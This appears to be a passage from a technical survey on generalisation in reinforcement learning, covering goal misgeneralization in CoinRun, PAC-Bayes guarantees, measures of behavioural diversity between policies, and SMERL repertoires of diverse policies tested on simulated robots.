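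More training environments help only if the policies in question perform differently in them. Training on a hundred thousand levels with the coin at the far right eliminated many clumsy policies, but not "run to the right". Varying the coin's position modestly did far more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Varying the position doesn't always work so well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region in the corner of a maze, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

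### The policy that memorises everything

A deeper difficulty is that the intersection may remove a particular memorising policy but never removes all of them. A policy that recognises each training environment from its first image and replays a stored solution succeeds in all n environments, so it belongs to S(n). If it fails in a new environment, a policy with one more stored solution belongs to S(n + 1).

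The same construction gives a stronger result. If a policy π succeeds in training, then a policy that acts like π in the n training environments and like any other policy ρ everywhere else also succeeds in training, however bad ρ is. So if the agent can tell environments apart, and the set of policies is rich enough to include such combinations, S(n) contains policies with every possible behaviour in a new environment, however large n is.

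Yet agents generalise better after training on more environments. In CoinRun, the gap between training and test scores narrowed as the number of training levels grew. Eliminating policies that fail on the added levels can't alone explain this, because some policies that memorise the training levels always remain. Part of the explanation must be that these policies become a smaller share of those that could succeed, or harder for the learner to reach.

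### What a large set of succeeding policies implies

We can't judge the risk of failure elsewhere by counting the policies that succeed in training, because the set of such policies is usually infinite and, as just shown, can contain every possible behaviour outside training. It is more useful to measure the probability that a *prior* assigns to the set. A prior is a probability distribution over policies that someone fixes before seeing the training environments. For example, filling a network's weights with random numbers defines a prior. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior succeeds in all n training environments.

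Suppose the n environments are independent draws from one source, and a policy is bad if it fails in more than a fraction r of all environments from that source. A bad policy succeeds in every draw with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) sets out this elementary step for classifiers. With r = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 1.7 in a billion, so bad policies that survive all thousand draws make up, on average, less than two billionths of the prior. If a millionth of the prior has succeeded, nearly all of that millionth must consist of good policies.

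PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) It concerns a distribution Q over policies, which may depend on the training environments, and a prior P, which may not. Let q be the average failure rate of Q's policies in training and R their average failure rate in new environments from the same source. (R is a failure rate here, not a return.) In the form that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use, for n of at least 8, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments:

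q ln(q/R) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − R)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. It is the average of ln(Q/P) over policies drawn from Q.

Now let Q be the prior restricted to succeeding policies. Policies that failed get probability zero, and to make the probabilities add up to 1 again, each succeeding policy gets 1/m times its prior probability. The ratio Q/P is therefore 1/m for every policy in Q, and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/m). Since no policy in Q failed in training, q = 0, and the left-hand side reduces to −ln(1 − R). The result is

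−ln(1 − R) ≤ (ln(1/m) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, give almost the same formula for classifiers, with slightly different constants. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it produces these limits:

| Share of the prior that succeeds (m) | Upper limit on failure rate in new environments (R) |
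|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰¹) | 50% |

The larger the share of policies that succeed in training, the tighter the limit on how badly a policy picked at random from them generalises. The limit depends on the share only through its logarithm, so it can still be useful when the share is tiny.

The last row covers memorisers, under a prior in which each policy's success in each environment is like an independent coin toss. The share of the prior that succeeds in all thousand environments is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Those policies succeeded by luck, so they fail in half of all new environments. The formula gives a limit of 50.4%, very close to the true rate of 50%. The sign that a set of succeeding policies consists of memorisers is that it takes up a tiny share of the prior, not that it contains few policies.

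### Where the guarantee stops

The formula gives no guarantee for an agent trained in a single environment. The theorem requires at least eight environments, and with n = 1 the right-hand side would allow a failure rate of 97.5% even if every policy in the prior succeeded. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the taxi policies, which learned one task in one town.

It also does not cover a distribution shift, because R is the failure rate in new environments from the same source. For the agent that runs right, R is the failure rate on new levels with the coin in the usual place, where the agent does very well. Majumdar and colleagues extend their theory to shifts of limited size, measured by a divergence between the old and new distributions of environments. But with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the new conditions had probability zero in training, as a coin in the middle of the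 level did, the divergence is infinite and the extension gives no limit on the failure rate.

R is also an average over policies. An R of 2% might mean that every succeeding policy fails in 2% of new environments, or that 2% of succeeding policies fail in all of them. R does not distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to someone deploying a single policy.

The most awkward limit is that training does not pick a succeeding policy at random. The theorem still holds for whatever distribution Q a learner produces, but Q's divergence from the prior then replaces ln(1/m). If Q contains only succeeding policies, this divergence is at least ln(1/m) and may be far larger. To apply their formula to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that ordinary training samples the region of error-free weights "close to uniformly". Brown and Young's agents kept their early goals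 through later training, which is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning in several stages samples this way.

Valle Pérez and colleagues offer a reason why memorisers might take up so little of the prior. They drew random weights for a small network with seven yes/no inputs and recorded which function each draw produced. The frequencies varied over an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, and the common functions were simple. This bias towards simplicity protects an agent from memorising a long table of solutions, but it may also steer the agent towards a simple wrong goal, such as "run to the right", because Langosco and colleagues expect learners to prefer substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one.

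### Guarantees for robots, and random guessing

Majumdar and colleagues avoid the assumption about random sampling by making the distribution Q itself the product of training. Their method looks for the Q that minimises training cost plus a penalty that grows with its divergence from the prior:

cost in new environments ≤ training cost + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The robot then draws its policy from Q. Since the designers know both Q and the prior, they can calculate the guarantee, and it holds whether or not the prior was a sensible one. (A poor prior only makes it weaker.)

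A wheeled robot trained in 1,000 simulated environments was guaranteed to cross new obstacle fields without collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate for grasping new ones was 70.6%. For a small drone the guaranteed rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a real netted area. That result is encouraging, but twenty trials are few, and the basic guarantee does not cover the shift from simulated to real flight.

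For classifiers, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) interprets m as the probability that random weights give no training errors. For small control problems, m can be estimated by trying random weights. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 small networks with random weights for each of several designs and ran each network for 20 episodes without any learning. On CartPole, over 3% of the simplest networks reached the score that counts as solving the task. They conclude that CartPole is too trivial to test sophisticated algorithms.

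On three other classic tasks, no random network of any design reached the required score. After 10,000 draws without a success, we can be about 95% confident that the share of successful networks for a design is below 3 in 10,000, but it could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. Direct guessing can therefore measure m only when m is fairly large, which is unlikely for tasks that need deep networks.

The share of policies that succeed depends on the prior as well as the task. On a version of MountainCar with continuous control, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, the best network without a hidden layer scored about 0, while the best with two hidden layers scored 96.1, above the required 90. Removing the constant "bias" inputs from the networks also improved the best scores on most tasks. A claim that a task "has many solutions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution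 of policies in which they are common.

### Training models to disagree

The permissive taxi policy contained a perfect solution, but extracting it required a full model of the new task. Some methods try to choose a model with much less information. They train several models to succeed on the training data but disagree on other inputs, then use a little new evidence to pick one.

Armstrong and colleagues describe two such methods from supervised learning. Damien Teney and others train a collection of models and penalise any two whose outputs respond to the inputs in similar ways, so that the models come to rely on different features. DivDis, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, gives a single network several outputs, called heads. All the heads have to fit the labelled examples, but DivDis penalises them if one head's answers on a further set of unlabelled examples carry information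 about another's. The unlabelled set has to include cases where the possible rules give different answers. If every picture still had the coin at the right-hand end, heads for "coin" and "right-hand end" would give the same answers.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, knew of no earlier use of this idea in reinforcement learning. They applied their own method, ACE, to the moved coin. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with rewards, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without rewards and saved the images. From the two sets of images, ACE produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

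| Agent | Levels with moved coins on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The person supplied one bit of information, and the score rose by 12.57 points over standard training. However, ACE is proprietary, and the comparison comes from its developers. The comparison also lacks a score for an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so we cannot tell how much of the possible improvement 71.70% represents. The agent practised on the new kind of level before its test, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

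One bit was enough because ACE had only two hypotheses and one of them was right. If ACE had instead come up with "run to the right" and "reach the end wall", which fit the training levels equally well, the agent would not have gone back for the coin, whichever answer it got.

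## What makes two policies different, and how difference is measured

ACE's two hypotheses differed in a way that mattered, which was whether the goal was the coin or the wall. Policies can also differ in many other ways, such as the buttons they press, the places they visit or how fast they travel. *Behavioural diversity* is how much policies differ in what they do, and it depends on which of these differences we measure.

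### Diversity of environments, data and partners

Researchers also use "diversity" to describe the training process. CoinRun, for example, has thousands of diverse levels, but an agent that trains on all of them learns a single policy.

Training data can be diverse too. Many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they keep learning from. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a more varied buffer helps an agent generalise. A good policy visits only some of the possible states, so an ordinary agent learns little about the rest, yet a test episode may begin in one of them. Weltevrede et al. call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions could lead to it during training. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is also optimal in any test that starts from reachable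 states.

The agents trained from 40 starting positions in a small world of four rooms. The rate of random exploratory actions declined over the first 50,000 steps for some agents and over as many as 500,000 for others, and the replay buffer kept everything. Longer exploration hardly changed the training return, but it raised returns from new starting positions that the agents could have reached during training. It also helped in rooms with a new layout, which they could not have reached.

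Training on varied data may make the policies from separate runs more alike. Policies that succeed from the 40 starts can behave in any way in states they never visit, and training in those states rules out some of these behaviours.

In games with several players, an agent's partners are part of its environment. In *self-play*, an agent trains only with copies of itself, and it often learns conventions that don't work with other partners. Training with varied partners makes this less likely. The agent may still learn only one policy, even though its partners' policies differ.

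### Varying levels and partners separately

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied levels and partners in separate experiments on four games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In Overcooked, two players cook soup together, and in Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete.

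In the first experiment, each agent trained with copies of itself on 1 to 10,000 levels, then played 100 new levels. The table shows average rewards.

| Game | Training levels, after 1 level | Training levels, after 10,000 | New levels, after 1 level | New levels, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 152.4 | 114.6 | 96.9 | 112.5 |
| Traffic Navigation | 65.5 | 59.0 | 6.3 | 58.9 |
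| Overcooked | 359.7 | 284.4 | 0.4 | 274.0 |
| Capture the Flag | 213.6 | 161.7 | 3.0 | 150.5 |

Training on more levels improved performance on new levels in every game, but usually reduced it on the training levels. In Capture the Flag, agents trained on 100 levels had the highest rating on a level that all the agents had trained on, but those trained on 10,000 had the highest rating on new levels. In HarvestPatch, an agent's companions mattered as much as its own training. Agents earned the most reward when they had trained on one level and played among agents trained on 10,000, and the least when this was reversed.

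The second experiment used a single level and populations of one to eight agents that trained together (up to sixteen in Capture the Flag). To measure how differently the agents in a population behaved, McKee and colleagues introduced *expected action variation*. They collect a pool of states, compare what each pair of agents would do in each state, and average the results:

EAV = average over pairs i, j and states s of ½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|

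EAV averages the total variation distance between two distributions of actions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. McKee and colleagues describe EAV as roughly the probability that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same state. This description is exact for deterministic policies, but two agents that each choose by tossing a fair coin act differently half the time and still have a distance of 0.

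After training, the agents played on the same level with players from other populations, so this experiment tested them with new partners but not on new levels.

| Game | EAV with 8 agents | Performance, population of 1 | Performance, population of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch (reward) | 0.49 | 191.6 | 184.2 |
| Traffic Navigation (reward) | 0.18 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked (reward) | 0.54 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
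| Capture the Flag (Elo rating) | 0.44 | 751 | 1,123 |

EAV rose with population size in all four games, but performance improved significantly only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, where the largest gain came from increasing the population from one agent to two. Traffic Navigation produced little variation, so agents had little to learn from. But HarvestPatch agents varied more than those in Capture the Flag and still did not improve significantly, so EAV can measure how differently partners act without indicating whether an agent benefits from meeting them.

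EAV detects diversity that designers build into a population. Populations of four HarvestPatch agents with different preferences about sharing rewards had an EAV of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for populations with identical preferences.

### Can varied levels replace varied partners?

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by self-play in a huge range of generated Overcooked kitchens. These agents worked better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen did, even in five standard kitchens where only the single-kitchen agents had trained. In 100 new kitchens, the single-kitchen agents scored nothing. With human partners, agents trained in the test kitchens by a method called E3T scored higher than the many-kitchen agents, but participants preferred working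 with the many-kitchen agents.

Training on varied levels does not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on varied goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much reward as agents that had also trained with varied partners. This combined method also earned the most reward with 73 human participants in Overcooked. Partner diversity doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the combined method also trained its agents to predict the next state, and performance in Overcooked clearly dropped without that training.

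In *PopGen* (2026), more diverse training partners raised the average reward with new partners, but the gains levelled off beyond a population of four. Which partners to choose depends on how diversity is measured. According to *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), most work in the field builds populations that are diverse by some metric, often one based on policies or trajectories.

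### The main measures

**Actions.** An action measure averages the difference between two policies' choices over a distribution q of states:

D(π₁, π₂) = average over s drawn from q of d(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s))

Here d can be total variation, as in EAV, or another distance between probability distributions. The designer also has to choose q.

**Visited states.** Let d_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s. One measure of the difference between two policies is the total variation distance between these shares:

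D(π₁, π₂) = ½ Σₛ |d₁(s) − d₂(s)|

Counting how often a policy visits each state ignores the order of the visits, which only a comparison of whole trajectories preserves. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) counts state-action pairs instead of states alone, and can give later visits less weight.

**Successor features.** Suppose a list of numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each state and action. For a simulated robot, it might contain the positions and speeds of the joints. A policy's expected features are their average over everything the policy does:

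ψ_π = Σ d_π(s, a) φ(s, a)

D(π₁, π₂) = ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖²

When the average discounts later steps, ψ is called the policy's *successor features*. If each state–action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, ψ is the list of visit shares, and the distance compares those shares directly. Zahavy and colleagues use this distance to train a set of policies that are far apart, while requiring each to earn at least a fraction α of the best return. This requirement resembles the margin ε, but is expressed as a proportion.

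**Behaviour descriptors.** A designer can also decide which aspects of behaviour should count. In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) describe a walking robot by the share of time that each foot touches the ground. A two-legged gait of (0.1, 0.6) uses the first foot 10% of the time and the second 60%. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a descriptor as an expected discounted sum of signals m:

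b(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ m(sₜ, aₜ)]

Apart from a constant factor, this is the formula for successor features. A descriptor differs in using only the few signals that someone considers important.

**The determinant of a similarity matrix.** A repertoire of several policies needs a score for the whole group. The average distance between pairs can mislead. Suppose two policies are at distance 1 and the agent keeps two copies of each. Four of the six pairs are then at distance 1, so the average is 0.67, although the repertoire contains only two ways of acting. A determinant exposes the copies. Fill a matrix K with the similarities

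Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as dissimilar. For two policies, det K = 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For any number of policies, a single exact copy makes it 0. This strictness is also a weakness, since ten different policies and one duplicate score 0 as well. Hedayatian and colleagues mention a method of this kind, DvD, by Jack Parker-Holder and others, but themselves penalise each similar pair separately.

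Another approach trains policies so that the states they visit reveal which policy is acting, which maximises the mutual information between the two.

### Three routes on a small grid

Suppose an agent starts at A, has to reach I, and can move only right or down.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

Policy 1 takes the route A–B–C–F–I, policy 2 takes A–D–E–F–I, and policy 3 takes A–B–E–H–I. Each needs four moves, so all three have the same return.

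The episode ends at I, so each policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four cells. Policies 1 and 2 both visit A and F. The share of time they spend in each of B, C, D and E differs by a quarter, so their state distance is ½ × 4 × ¼ = 0.5. The other two pairs also share two cells, so the distance for each is also 0.5.

For the action distance, let q be the average of the two policies' visit shares. Policies 1 and 2 disagree at A, which has a weight of ¼. B, D and E each lie on only one policy's route, so the comparison there depends on what the other policy would do in that cell. If each policy would go right wherever its route leaves the choice open, they agree in all three cells and their distance is 0.25. If each would go down, they disagree in all three, which have a weight of ⅛ each, and the distance rises to 0.625.

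| Pair | Common cell besides A | State distance | Action distance, "right" elsewhere | Action distance, "down" elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | F | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 3 | B | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | E | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The two versions of each policy behave identically in training, yet the pair that is closest in one column is tied for farthest in the other. If a measure compares actions in states outside a policy's own route, it depends partly on behaviour that training did not determine. Including that behaviour is useful if a new environment will push the agent off its route, but otherwise it adds noise.

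Now suppose something blocks F. Policies 1 and 2 both fail, while policy 3 still reaches the goal. An agent that can keep only two policies should therefore include policy 3. The state distance can't guide this choice, because it measures how much two routes overlap but not where, and it is 0.5 for every pair.

In the river valley, the bridge and the riverside path share no ground. Measured by visited states, they can be as far apart as the bridge and the road, but the same flood closes both the bridge and the path. A descriptor that records each route's height above the river would put the bridge and the path close together and the road far from both.

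### Speed, redundant actions and idle players

If the agent on the grid had a third action, waiting, a slow version of policy 1 could wait with probability ½ at every step. On average it would spend twice as long in each cell, but its share of time in each cell would stay the same, so the state distance between the fast and slow versions would be 0. The action distance would be 0.5. Velocity, one of the descriptors that Grillotti and colleagues use, would also separate them, and speed matters when a robot has to take a corner in the rain.

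Two policies can have a large action distance and still follow the same path. If a controller has two buttons that both move a character to the right, a policy that uses one button and a policy that uses the other have an action distance of 1 wherever they move right. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it becomes important if one of the buttons breaks.

Irrelevant behaviour can also inflate the diversity score. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated football team with one idle player far from the attack. If that player's policy chooses actions at random, a measure based on actions can give a high score even though the team plays as before. A measure based on states avoids this only if the player stays in place, because any change in the player's position counts as a difference in state.

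### How far apart are the states?

Fu and colleagues argue that policies can look the same to a person and still score as highly diverse. In their example, set on a 5 × 5 grid, policies 1 and 2 both zigzag along the diagonal, and most people would call them similar, while policy 3 follows the edge.

| Measure | Both diagonal (1 and 2) | Diagonal and edge (1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between actions | ∞ | ∞ |
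| Earth mover's distance between actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The first measure does not distinguish the pairs, because it is infinite whenever one policy takes an action that the other never takes. The second ranks them in the wrong order. The third measures how far one policy's visits would have to move to match the other's, and its ranking matches how different the pairs look.

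Measures of visit shares have a related fault, since they record whether two policies visit the same states but not how far apart different states are. If two routes have no cells in common, their distance is the same whether they run side by side or at opposite ends of the grid. Fu and colleagues therefore match the states that one policy visits with those that the other visits, and average an increasing function g of the distance between them:

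D(π₁, π₂) = average over matched pairs (s, s′) of g(d(s, s′))

They used this measure to train sets of policies for simulated football, and counted the distinct strategies in each set by the routes of the passes. In a corner-kick scenario, sets of four policies contained 3.0 strategies on average. When the same method used a measure based on actions instead, the average was 1.7, lower than the 2.0 from repeating ordinary training with new random seeds. Each average is over only three runs.

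The strategy count depends on a descriptor that people chose, the passing route, and general-purpose measures don't always match it. In a counter-attack scenario, repeated ordinary training produced the widest spread of visited states of any method tested, but only 1.7 strategies, compared with 3.3 for one version of Fu and colleagues' method. Fu and colleagues also accept weaker policies to increase diversity. In one set of counter-attack policies, the first won 48% of its games on average and the fourth won 17%, so the fourth would not count as a succeeding policy under a strict margin.

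Distance between states does not solve the problem of the blocked cell either, because the earth mover's distance on the 3 × 3 grid is one cell for all three pairs.

### Matching the measure to the change

A measure helps to predict transfer only if it separates policies along the dimension in which environments will change. For changes of reward, the successor-feature formula shows why. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ, then, apart from a constant factor,

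return of π₁ − return of π₂ = w · (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

Two policies with nearly the same ψ will therefore earn nearly the same return under any such reward, provided the weights are not too large. Policies with very different ψ can earn different returns, but they may not, because the new reward may depend only on features in which they agree. If the reward depends on something missing from φ, a small distance no longer guarantees similar returns.

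The argument also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. When a flood closes the bridge, the policy that crosses it no longer visits the same states, so its ψ from training is out of date. Similarly, the 82 taxi networks were at distance 0 from one another on every state they reached in training, yet some behaved differently once there were more jobs.

A designer who knows what is likely to change can choose a descriptor accordingly. Foot contact suits a robot that may damage a leg, because it separates gaits that depend on that leg from gaits that hardly use it. But it might not separate a gait that grips on ice from one that slips.

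A designer who had a list of possible changes and their probabilities could calculate how often two policies would fail together without measuring their behaviour. In the river valley, the bridge and the path fail together with probability 0.2, and the bridge and the road with probability 0. When nobody can write such a list, general measures of behaviour can be used instead, but their value depends on how well the chosen features reflect what will change.

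## Why several solutions to one task can transfer better than one

An agent that has kept several policies can switch to another when one stops working. This helps only if the policies do not all stop working at once. The river valley is simple enough to show how much this condition matters.

### What a second route is worth

Suppose the agent enters the new world with a repertoire of routes, tries each of them once and then commits to the best. The trials are free, as in the protocol of Kumar and colleagues. Under each condition w, the agent then earns the highest return that any of its routes earns there, so the expected return of a repertoire is

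value = Σ p(w) × (highest return under condition w)

With only the bridge, this is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.72.

| Repertoire | No change (0.7) | Flood (0.2) | Rockfall (0.1) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Road | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.774 |
| Bridge and path | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Bridge and road | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.892 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.892 |

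The path has a higher training return than the road, but an agent that already knows the bridge gains nothing by learning the path, because the path does not beat the bridge under any condition. Learning the road instead adds 0.172, all of it from floods. Even an agent that knows only the road does better than one that knows both the bridge and the path.

The path is a poor backup because it fails in the same worlds as the bridge. If separate, independent events closed each route with probability 0.2, the pair would be worth 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.861. Each route would fail as often as the bridge does now, but when one failed, the agent could usually take the other.

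These figures also depend on the agent having trials in which to find a route that works. In zero-shot transfer, an agent that starts with the bridge and can't see the flood before it sets out has an expected result of 0.72, whatever other routes it has learned.

### From unknown environments to known policies

The calculation used a list of conditions and their probabilities. Kumar and colleagues want a repertoire that works without such a list, after training in a single environment. They call their method SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), and they justify it by replacing unknown environments in their argument with policies the agent can practise now.

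They start from the repertoire they would like to have. Let M be the training environment, M′ a test environment and Π̄ a repertoire. The goal is

max over Π̄ of [ min over M′ of ( max over π in Π̄ of R_M′(π) ) ]

The innermost maximum means that the agent uses whichever of its policies does best in M′. The minimum is the lowest of these best results across the test environments, and the outer maximum selects the repertoire for which that minimum is highest. In the valley, the worst result is 0 for the bridge and the path together, and 0.86 for the bridge and the road together.

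The agent can't train on environments it has never met, so Kumar and colleagues limit the test environments to what they call the *MDP robustness set*. An environment M′ belongs to this set if its best policy

- earns a return in M within ε of the best possible there, and
- produces the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, in M and in M′.

The best policy for every such environment therefore belongs to the policy robustness set, which Kumar and colleagues define as the deterministic policies that succeed in training by the margin ε. Conversely, every policy in that set is the best one for some environment in the MDP robustness set. They prove this by altering the transition probabilities, but altering the reward is simpler. If the dynamics of M stay the same and the reward is 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other, the policy is optimal and moves through the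 environment exactly as it did in training.

So an agent that had learned every succeeding policy would be ready for every environment in the set. Learning them all is demanding, partly because the set includes environments nobody expects to meet, such as a valley where the robot earns reward for taking the riverside path.

The next step replaces return with resemblance. Because the best policy for M′ moves the same way in M, the agent can look for it without leaving M. The new goal is

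max over Π̄ of [ min over succeeding π̂ of ( max over π in Π̄ of E[ln p(τ | π)] ) ]

where τ is a trajectory produced by π̂. A repertoire scores well if, for every succeeding policy, one of its members would be likely to produce the same trajectories.

The last step turns this into something a learner can maximise. The input z tells the network which of its policies to follow, and the *mutual information* between z and the trajectory is

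I(τ; z) = H(z) − H(z | τ)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z before observing the agent's trajectory τ, and H(z | τ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Kumar and colleagues show that maximising I(τ; z) while keeping every policy's return within ε of the best gives the same repertoire as the previous goal. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics and at least as many values of z as there are policies in the policy robustness set.

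Kumar and colleagues could not come close to testing the second assumption. Their experiments used five or six policies, while a ten-by-ten grid on which the agent moves only right or down has 48,620 shortest routes. With too few policies, some successful behaviour is left uncovered. The researchers note that choosing which behaviour to cover would then require a measure of distance between trajectories, which mutual information doesn't provide.

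For two equally likely policies, I(τ; z) is at most ln 2, about 0.69, and any two routes that an observer can always tell apart reach this maximum. In the valley, the bridge and the path therefore score the same as the bridge and the road, although the first pair is worth 0.72 in the new world and the second 0.892. An agent trained with this objective may learn the more useful pair, but the objective does not favour it over the other.

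### What the new environment has to be like

The argument depends on the two conditions that define the MDP robustness set. The flooded valley meets both if ε is 0.05. The best policy there is to take the road, and its return in training is 0.04 below the optimum. The water never touches the road, so the robot drives along it as before. If ε is 0.03, the flooded valley is outside the set and the argument does not apply to it.

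A change that affects every route breaks the second condition. If ice covers the whole valley, the robot slides wherever it goes, so no policy produces its old trajectories. One of the three routes might still get it to the goal, but the theory gives no reason to expect this. A change can also rule out every solution except those that did poorly in training, such as a long detour with a return of 0.60. The agent will not have learned these because the margin excludes them.

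Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They expect their method to work when the environment changes in a few places and there is another nearly optimal way around the changes, as when someone puts a new obstacle in a robot's path.

### How SMERL trains and selects policies

Whole trajectories are too complicated to compare directly, so SMERL works with single states. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees a state and estimates the probability q(z | s) that each policy produced it. The policy then receives a diversity reward

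r̃ = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

With five equally likely policies, p(z) is 0.2 for each. The reward is ln 5, about 1.61, in a state where the discriminator identifies the policy with certainty, 0 in a state that reveals nothing about the policy, and −1.39 in a state where the discriminator assigns the true policy a probability of only 0.05. Each policy therefore gets more reward for visiting states that the others do not.

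(Kumar and colleagues justify the use of single states with the claim that the sum of I(s; z) over all steps is a lower bound on I(τ; z). This is false in general, because two states that each reveal z would count the same information twice. The average over steps is a valid lower bound, however, and for episodes of fixed length it has the same maximum, so the method does not depend on the error.)

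At the start of each episode, the program picks z at random. It runs the policy and compares its return with the best that an ordinary agent achieved. The reward for each step is then

r + c·r̃ if the return is within ε of the best, and r otherwise

where c sets the weight of diversity. A policy that has fallen below the bar therefore learns only from the task until it recovers. The policies and the discriminator update after every episode, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that maximises return while keeping actions fairly random.

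In a simple test, a point had to cross an empty square to the opposite corner. Six policies trained with SMERL took distinct paths, while nearly all of the six trained with SAC alone went straight. One obstacle in the middle could have stopped every policy that went straight.

In a new environment the agent learns nothing further. It runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

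### Obstacles, forces and failed motors

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah had to run to a goal, while the two-legged Walker and one-legged Hopper had to move at a set speed. After training, the researchers placed an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few steps, or switched off some motors for a while. They made each disturbance stronger until every method failed on most of the tests.

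SMERL with five policies matched or beat ordinary SAC on all three robots under all three disturbances. The results are averages over three training runs, a small number for methods whose outcomes vary this much.

Some of the gain comes from just having five policies to choose from. Five policies trained by SAC without a diversity reward did better than one in every test except HalfCheetah with an obstacle. SMERL did better than those five, which is better evidence that diversity helps. Another variant always included the diversity reward, even for policies that fell short of the return SMERL requires. It did better than SMERL when Walker's motors failed and somewhat better when Walker met an obstacle, but elsewhere it was no better and often worse. RARL, which trains one policy against an adversary that pushes it, did better than a single SAC policy under forces and motor failures but worse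 with obstacles, and it needed five times as much training.

Kumar and colleagues also report results for each of the five policies in one training run. The next table shows their returns on HalfCheetah under increasing force. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The last column shows how much is gained by switching from policy 5, which did best in training, to the best policy under each force.

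| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 0 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 0 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 | 201.4 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 | 385.8 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 | 144.2 |
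| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 | 44.2 |

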